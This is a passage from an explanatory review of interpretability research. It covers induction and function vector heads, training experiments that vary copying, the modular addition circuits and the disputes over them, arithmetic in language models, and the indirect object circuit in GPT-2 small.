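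They then ablated between 1% and 20% of heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random heads. This agrees with earlier work by Crosbie and Shutova, who reported drops of up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

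But some of those induction heads also scored highly as function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads and removed the remaining induction heads, the effect on models with more than a billion parameters was about as small as that of removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of only small models could have missed the difference.

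The order reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the fall in loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference was smaller in larger models. The two papers therefore appear to contradict each other largely because they used different measures.

The way these heads develop during training is harder to interpret. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector heads were strong. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction may help models learn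 the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs throughout training, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

### Copying words rather than tokens

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found another kind of head that complicates the choice between the two. A head that copies one token at a time would have trouble translating a word like "waxwing", which is three tokens ("w", "ax" and "wing"), because the translation may have a different number. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy a whole word or name.

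They tested attention heads at the position just before a repeated word. An ordinary induction head should raise the probability of the word's first token, while a head that carries the whole word should also raise the probability of the second token once the first is in place. They patched each head's output from a prompt that contained the word into one that didn't, and measured the increase in the second token's probability over 1,024 names and other subjects. In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found heads that had this effect and called them concept induction heads. These heads attend to the end of a word, where models tend to gather its meaning, and overlap little with the heads that copy single tokens.

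Ablating the heads in each route impaired different tasks. The models had to reproduce a list of ten words, either unchanged or as translations, synonyms or antonyms. Removing the top concept induction heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the top token-copying heads were removed instead, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy English words after either ablation, since either route can do this. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia.

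When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. With the same number removed, Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a shorter expression intended to do the same thing.

They also showed how concept induction heads differ from function vector heads. They took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but not the meaning. So in translation, concept induction heads carry the word's meaning and function vector heads carry the output language. The separation isn't complete, since in each of the two Llama models, one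 head ranked highest on both measures.

This partly supports the 2022 hypothesis, which had always included a "fuzzy" form of induction that works on similar meanings. Feucht and colleagues think that concept induction may matter more for in-context learning than token copying does. But Olsson and colleagues had defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens and argued that the same heads also performed the more abstract induction. Their translation head already fitted that definition poorly, scoring only 0.20 for copying, against 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. If concept induction heads count as induction heads, the hypothesis holds up better, but the usual test for induction heads will miss many of them.

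### Training a model to copy less

Ablating a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads to learn. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training. Whenever a pair of tokens had already appeared in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared, predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mrs" doesn't reduce the loss, so training encourages copying much less. They call the method Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

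They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. The smaller amount of training signal didn't explain this. They also trained a model with the same number of tokens excluded from the loss at random, and after 5,000 steps it copied with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for Hapax.

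The Hapax model was still capable of few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that, like the capitals example, require producing an answer rather than finding it in the prompt. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. With those cases removed, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model scored 22.1%. On this stricter test, both models began to learn the tasks at about the same point in training. Function vector heads still formed in the Hapax model and mattered for its performance.

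The experiment also helps explain the original phase change. Copying could predict almost a third of the training tokens, so learning to copy produces a sudden improvement in average loss. When Şahin and colleagues measured the fall in loss only at tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no sudden jump, and the two models did not differ significantly.

The sharp rise of induction heads is therefore not a necessary step towards few-shot learning, at least at this size. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could still be true, because Hapax reduced copying without eliminating it. A stricter variant of Hapax, which also excluded repeats of similar tokens, cut copying accuracy by 89%. On the stricter test, this variant still beat the normal model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. Under ordinary scoring, it did worse on most of the tasks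 with a significant difference. The accuracies are all low, and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Training a model to copy more

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite by adding snippets of 20 random tokens, each snippet followed by an exact copy, to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The snippets were common at first and gradually disappeared. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

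At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but few-shot performance stayed about the same. Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible doesn't make a model depend on it. Their largest models are weaker evidence for this. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger induction peaks, with 12 heads showing some induction against 6 in the best model trained with snippets. It also did best on a set of 19 simple few-shot tasks, which is compatible with induction heads being useful.

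In their ablations of the models trained only on natural text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered the score on those tasks by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5%, from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the same number of random heads raised the score by 17.0% in the smallest model and lowered it by 4.2% and 4.0% in the other two. Yin and Steinhardt found this comparison misleading as evidence for induction heads, because it doesn't separate heads that are only induction heads from those that also act as function vector heads. Copying should also help on several of the 19 tasks, which involve selecting an item from the prompt.

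### Why induction heads turn up so often

Induction heads are probably the best-replicated finding among the five examples, however much of in-context learning they explain. Outside researchers checked the finding in comments published alongside the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reliably found the heads in its own two-layer models. His team replaced the previous-token head's attention with an idealised version that attended only to the previous token, which avoided 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would have caused. A simple idealised induction head avoided about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens added another 10%. The basic description was right but left out part of what the head did. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in publicly available GPT-2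 and GPT-Neo models. Yin and Steinhardt later found similar induction scores across their 12 models.

Trott offers two reasons for this success. First, language models are trained to predict the next token, and finding what followed the same token earlier is a direct way to do that. Second, the definition of an induction head refers only to tokens and their order, whereas many proposed mechanisms depend on researchers' own concepts. The Hapax experiment supports the first reason, because removing the reward for copying left the model with fewer and weaker induction heads.

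Reward can't be the whole explanation, though. Sabry and Belz also trained models on snippets followed by the same tokens in reverse order, and heads for copying backwards hardly developed.

Even here, the function recurs more than the details do. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after that copy. Trott lists relative position in the model among the things that tend to carry over, but in the 2022 results induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models and mostly in the first half of the models with 24 and 40 layers. A head's wider role can also vary. In GPT-2 small, for example, some induction heads help the model pick the right name.

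If Trott is right, induction heads recur for a reason that few other circuits share. Copying would have helped predict almost a third of the tokens in the text that Şahin and colleagues used. Very little text requires a model to choose between names such as Mary and John.

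## Modular addition: a complete explanation of a very small network

Researchers have repeatedly found induction heads in ordinary language models. The circuit for modular addition, however, comes from a transformer that only performs this task, so researchers could try to explain the whole network.

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. The task became a test case because of a puzzle about training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets and found that a network could go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen problems long after it had fitted its training problems. They called this grokking. It was unclear what the network was still learning, since it had already memorised its training problems.

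Nanda and colleagues took up the puzzle to learn why networks sometimes gain abilities abruptly. They hoped to find a quantity inside the network that changed smoothly before the jump and explained it. Modular addition suited this purpose because, with a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 questions, each with one right answer, so they could test a network on all of them. Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, had also reduced the network to a single layer that still grokked, and had noticed that its activations were surprisingly periodic.

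### Adding numbers as angles

The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input, and outputs its answer at the equals sign. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle, an algorithm that later papers call the Clock.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the algorithm puts 9 at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The algorithm then gives every possible answer c a score:

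score of c = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. Its starting vectors contain the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and it has to combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

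cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270 and 150 degrees, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

Both identities multiply a function of the first number by a function of the second. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies from each position by the attention it gives that position, and both can vary with the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads computed roughly such products. The other two seemed to strengthen the signal.

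A single circle would work badly for 113 numbers, because neighbouring answers on it would have almost the same score. The network used five circles, each with a different frequency, which sets how far around the circle adding one moves a number. At frequency 14, adding one moves it 14/113 of a turn. An answer that is wrong by 8 then scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Only the right answer scores highest on all five circles, so its total is clearly the highest when the network adds the scores.

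### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, to look for this structure throughout the network. Only five of the 56 possible frequencies mattered in the network's later parts: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Cosines of the predicted form at these frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. A formula with a single frequency also closely described 433 of the 512 neurons.

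The ablations were the most convincing evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else, which was apparently noise, reduced it by 70%. The explanation also implied that the output depended on ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas increased the loss by only 3%.

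Nanda and colleagues wrote formulas for what most of the neurons should compute on every input, and the network still worked when they replaced those neurons' outputs with the formulas' values. This was a more demanding test than showing that certain parts of the network matter.

### What happens during grokking

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could look for them earlier in training. They defined two measures:

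- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the general solution improves.
- Excluded loss is its loss on the training problems when those frequencies are missing. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

Training had three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised its training problems without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the circuit was forming, even though the usual measures showed no change and performance on unseen problems stayed poor. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network discarded the memorised answers, and its loss on unseen problems suddenly dropped.

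Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks the weights. The general solution works with smaller weights than the memorised one, so the network gradually shifts to it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes how Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. The theory correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising. For two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes the frequencies the final solution doesn't need.

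Grokking can occur outside arithmetic, and networks trained on arithmetic don't always grok. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking disappeared when they gave the network enough training problems.

Their measures also require someone to reverse-engineer the finished network to learn which frequencies to track, and even then the measures couldn't predict when the jump would come. The explanation didn't establish why training finds waves, a question that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes as not fully answered by earlier work. The paper points out that a network's ability to add with waves doesn't mean that training must lead it to them, and it tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

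### The pizza algorithm

In the Clock algorithm, attention performs the multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could only average the two numbers' vectors. Both learned addition modulo 59, but the constant-attention model appeared to use a different algorithm.

This algorithm starts with the same circle. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, it takes the midpoint between the points at 270 and 150 degrees. The midpoint is at 210 degrees, half a radius from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock again.

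The doubling also deals with midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210, and doubling 30 gives 60 as well. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this one line through the centre. Other answers have other lines, which divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. The score for each answer is:

score of c = |cos(30° × (a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

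The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. For 9 + 5, the first factor is 0.5, so the right answer scores 0.5 rather than 1. When the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores 0. This happens for 10 + 4, which also makes 2, and for 9 + 3, which has a different sum.

The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. With only one circle left, Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network was right 32.8% of the time. With three, it was right 91.4% of the time, and the ordinary network was right 100% of the time.

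For single circles isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The pizza algorithm needs absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used neither algorithm. They concluded that even a simple task with a familiar solution doesn't determine what a network will learn. A network very similar to one that uses the Clock, with the same accuracy, could therefore work differently.

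### Shuffles, and a dispute over one network

Modular addition was also a good place to test universality, Olah and colleagues' claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for a more general version of the Clock. They trained networks on mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. Rotations of a clock hand form a group, as do shuffles of a pack of cards.

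Chughtai and colleagues' main example was the 120 ways of shuffling five items. The network is given two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both. They proposed that it turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. If the operations are turns of a clock, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the Clock. Just two patterns predicted by this theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.

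*A Toy Model of Universality* found evidence for a weak form of universality. Its networks always used matrix types from the list that the theory allowed, but which types they learned, and in what order, varied with the random starting point. Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar. The networks from their five training runs all used waves, but with different sets of three to five frequencies.

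*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the experiment with the same architecture and task, and reached a different conclusion. It found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, almost all the network's neurons sorted shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send the first item to fifth place. Membership in enough cosets identifies a shuffle uniquely.

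The simplest such neurons track whether a shuffle is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Combining an even shuffle with an odd one always gives an odd one. A neuron can add 1 if the first shuffle is even and subtract 1 if it is odd, and do the reverse for the second. The total is zero when the two match, and positive only when the first is even and the second is odd. A second neuron can detect the opposite mismatch.

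Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. In the even-odd example, the neuron's total stays at zero for matching shuffles if both contributions change sign, but not if only one does. Reversing both signs throughout the networks left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

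Most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues was consistent with either explanation. The patterns in the network's scores were real, but a network that counts shared cosets produces them too. Stander and colleagues noted that it was hard to be confident in an interpretation even with a small network, a complete list of inputs and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed and proposed an explanation that partly reconciled their accounts. They also used a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should allow someone to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. For the shuffles of five items, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but not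 for the rest, and the calculation was three times as fast as trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

### Are the Clock and the pizza the same?

Two papers from 2025 argue that networks trained on modular addition differ less than they had seemed to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clock and the pizza as versions of one algorithm that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders for several small divisors can be enough to identify it. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4, and the only hour from 0 to 11 that fits both is 2.

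Prime numbers such as 59 and 113 can't be factored into smaller numbers, so networks can only approximate this method. McCracken and colleagues argue that each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and that neurons with different frequencies together narrow the possibilities to one. They found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in MLPs, with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

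This unifies the two algorithms partly by describing them less precisely. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search on different data structures. The shared description helps in knowing what to expect from a new network, but editing the network's weights still requires the details. McCracken and colleagues also leave some basic questions open, including how many neurons a network needs for each frequency.

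Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the pizza, grouped each network's neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs together. Both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in the same flat disc, as expected from adding the two points on the circle. In both, the groups also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered the mark of a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures were almost indistinguishable on the paper's main measure.

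If this is right, the best-known step of the original explanation, in which attention multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles, is wrong for these networks. The new experiments used a modulus of 59, so they didn't re-examine the 113-number network. They also leave much of the explanation intact, because the Clock and the pizza both start with numbers on circles and end with cosines of a + b − c. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) supports the importance of waves. It found that keeping only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP's activations preserved a similar network's solution, and that those components were also necessary.

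Researchers are still extending the approach to nearby tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies it to modular multiplication, which discrete logarithms convert into addition. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies complete multiplication tables for moduli such as 165. These tables include operations that can't be undone, such as multiplying by zero, so theories based on groups don't fully cover them.

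### How language models add

Adding 36 and 59 in a language model differs from modular addition because the sum doesn't wrap around and the model has learned arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text. Researchers have still found circles in language models. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises several of the findings. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that models represent numbers with Fourier features, which are waves of different lengths. The MLP layers use long waves to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers use short ones for modular arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a circle with steady movement along a line. To add two numbers, a model uses their helices to build the helix for the sum.

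Circles could help with ordinary sums too. On a clock with ten hours, each unit is 36 degrees. In the sum 36 + 59, the last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. This gives the last digit of the answer but not its size. Combining it with a rough estimate that the sum is in the nineties gives 95.

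Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another determined its last digit. But the second path relied on features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which is more like looking up an entry in a table than adding angles.

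Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. On this view, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together they make the right answer more likely.

The heuristics and the helix can largely be reconciled, because the helix mainly describes how a model represents numbers, while the heuristics describe what its neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Finding waves in a model is therefore weak evidence that it uses the Clock.

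*Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds another reason for caution. It reports that Fourier structure in number representations is universal across language models, but only some models arrange numbers so that a simple linear test can separate them. The structure also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. In models trained only on addition, an answer that spans several tokens requires the model to compute sums modulo 1,000, and circles emerge. If the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and whether circles emerge depends on the training algorithm. The original showcase network did not have these alternatives because its whole task was modular.

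Other studies suggest that language models break addition into smaller parts. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) examined a simpler operation, adding 1. Given examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by "3 + 3 =", the models learned to answer 7.

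In Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues identified six attention heads that carried the extra 1. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from ordinary addition, the model went back to ordinary addition every time. Each head produced only part of the shift. One raised the score of the next number up, another the scores of all larger digits, and weaker heads outside the six lowered the scores of the original number and the one below it. Ye and colleagues found similar circuits, with some variation, in three other models.

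The showcase would be most relevant to language models on problems that wrap around. Yet *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts. The small network had to learn a circular method because it had no other method to reuse, whereas a language model can reuse the ordinary addition it has already learned.

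## How GPT-2 small picks the right name: the indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small learned to pick the right name in a sentence as a by-product of learning to continue all kinds of text from web pages, whereas researchers trained the modular addition network for a single task. Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to explain this ability. As far as they knew, theirs was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

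Their standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). The team filled its 15 templates with random names from a list of 100 and measured the right name's score minus the other name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, since other words could also come next.

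### Three steps, carried out by attention heads

A simple algorithm is enough for these sentences, and Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small implements it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

In the model, this takes several groups of attention heads, each of which uses what earlier groups have added to the residual stream.

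The first groups detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and add a signal that the token has appeared before, and where. Four induction heads provide the same information in two steps. First, at "went", the word after the first "John", two previous-token heads record that "John" came just before. The induction heads at the second "John" then match that record and attend to "went".

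On ordinary text, an induction head would use this to raise the score of "went" as the next word. In this circuit, its output signals that "John" is a repeat and where the first "John" was. Two of the four heads passed the usual tests for induction heads on repeated random tokens, so those two seem to be ordinary induction heads with a second use. The other two had less clear attention patterns. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads' output carries the position.

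The information is now at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" to the second "John" and copy the information across. It then becomes part of the query that determines where later heads attend, steering them away from "John".

Three name mover heads complete the task by attending from the word "to" to the earlier names and copying the names they attend to. On average, they give 59% of their attention to the right name. When the team replaced what the S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

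The team also checked that name movers copy names in general. They passed the vector for a name through each head's copying weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Passing on a position

The S-inhibition heads' output could encode either the name to avoid ("John") or the position of the name to avoid. To separate these possibilities, the team patched the heads' output from altered sentences into the original run. One altered sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", still repeats "John", but the first "John" is in a different position.

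Patching from sentences like this reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When the altered sentence had the same pattern of repetition but unrelated names, the logit difference only fell to 2.45. With both signals reversed, it was −3.16. A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it is reversed. The name signal counts as 0 when it concerns an unrelated name.

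The position signal is therefore more than twice as strong. Further patching traced it to the duplicate token and induction heads. The position seems to be relative, like "nine tokens back", because patching from sentences with extra words at the beginning did not change the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues compare this to a pointer, which in programming gives the location of data instead of the data itself. The heads mostly mark a place in the sentence that the name movers should ignore, so "Remove any name that appears more than once" is a rather loose description of the second step.

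### Tracing the circuit backwards

The team found the heads in reverse order, starting from the output. Ordinary activation patching is poorly suited to tracing these connections because changing one head's output can affect everything after it. Patching an S-inhibition head would have a large effect on the answer, but the experiment wouldn't show that the effect passes through the name movers.

Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which measures the effect of one part on another along direct connections only. It needs a second sentence that lacks the relevant information. They used sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated and there is no single right answer. To find out whether a head directly affects where the name movers attend, the procedure is:

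1. Run the model on both sentences and save the outputs of all the heads.
2. Run the Mary sentence again, but give the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the queries that the name movers would now compute.
3. Run the Mary sentence a final time, overwriting only the name movers' queries with the saved ones. Let everything later in the model respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

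Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks any effect that would pass through them. The MLPs are not held fixed, so an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

In the first round, the researchers looked for heads that directly affect the output and found the name movers. Next, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Two more rounds led them to the duplicate token and induction heads, and then to the previous-token heads. Other researchers developed the technique into a formal way to state and test claims about which parts matter in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). *The Same But Different* (2024) called it the field's most standard and widely accepted technique.

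The team also used the three-name sentences to calculate the averages for ablation. They had first made the mistake of replacing heads' outputs with averages over ordinary sentences from the task. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads then had little effect, which made these heads look unimportant. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so the averages still carried the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. Averages over three-name sentences remove that information too. The team calculated them separately for each template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

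### Heads that oppose the answer and heads in reserve

The groups described so far contain 16 heads. The other ten in the circuit do not appear in the three-step algorithm at all.

Two of the circuit's heads are negative name movers. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) later explained one of these heads more fully. The head lowers the score of a token that has appeared in the text and that earlier parts of the model already predict.

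The team found the remaining eight heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three they knew of. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name, and one of the negative name movers had begun to help. The team called the eight most influential of the new contributors backup name movers. Four of them closely resemble ordinary name movers, while others attend equally to both names or mainly to "John".

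Wang and colleagues suggested that the model has backup heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks with spare parts. Dropout can't be the whole explanation if models trained without it also compensate for missing heads. A commenter on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video Neel Nanda made with three of the paper's authors, reported signs of such compensation in GPT-Neo, which participants in the discussion recalled had been trained without dropout. In one layer, ablating any of three induction-like heads improved the model's predictions on repeated random tokens, but ablating those three made the predictions worse once a fourth such head was gone. The commenter's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent.

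### Why one score was not enough

To test the whole circuit, the team ablated all heads outside it. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit was 87% faithful. The team left the MLPs on because it studied only attention heads. The MLPs are clearly necessary, since ablating all of them after the first makes the full model prefer "John".

Wang and colleagues used an imaginary model to explain why they tested more than faithfulness. The model contains two identical circuits that run side by side, and it gets the answer right if either one works. If a researcher finds only the first circuit and ablates everything else, the model still gets the answer right. The researcher's explanation therefore gets a perfect score for faithfulness even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

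The omission becomes visible when the researcher also removes the first circuit. Nothing is left of the proposed explanation, but the full model still gives the right answer, because it has the second circuit. The team's completeness test applies this idea to any set of heads K within a circuit:

incompleteness score = |logit difference of the circuit without K − logit difference of the full model without K|

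For a complete circuit, this score should be small whichever heads K contains. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so the team could test only a sample. Random subsets gave small scores, as did removing one whole group at a time. The team then searched for the worst cases by building sets one head at a time, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). Removing the same few heads from the circuit and the model could therefore leave their logit differences very far apart. The sets mixed heads from several groups, so the team couldn't tell what the circuit was missing.

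A simpler circuit had only 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so by faithfulness alone it was the better explanation. It was less complete in tests on random subsets of heads and on whole groups of heads, but both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores in the search for worst cases.

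The third test, minimality, checks for heads that don't belong. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference enough in at least one situation, even if only when other heads are already missing. In the imaginary model, each of the two circuits matters only when the other is off. All 26 heads passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some passed narrowly, including two backup heads with effects of just 0.04.

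The tests therefore give good evidence that the listed heads take part in the task, and evidence that the list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues reported both results and said they didn't understand what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Predicting a mistake

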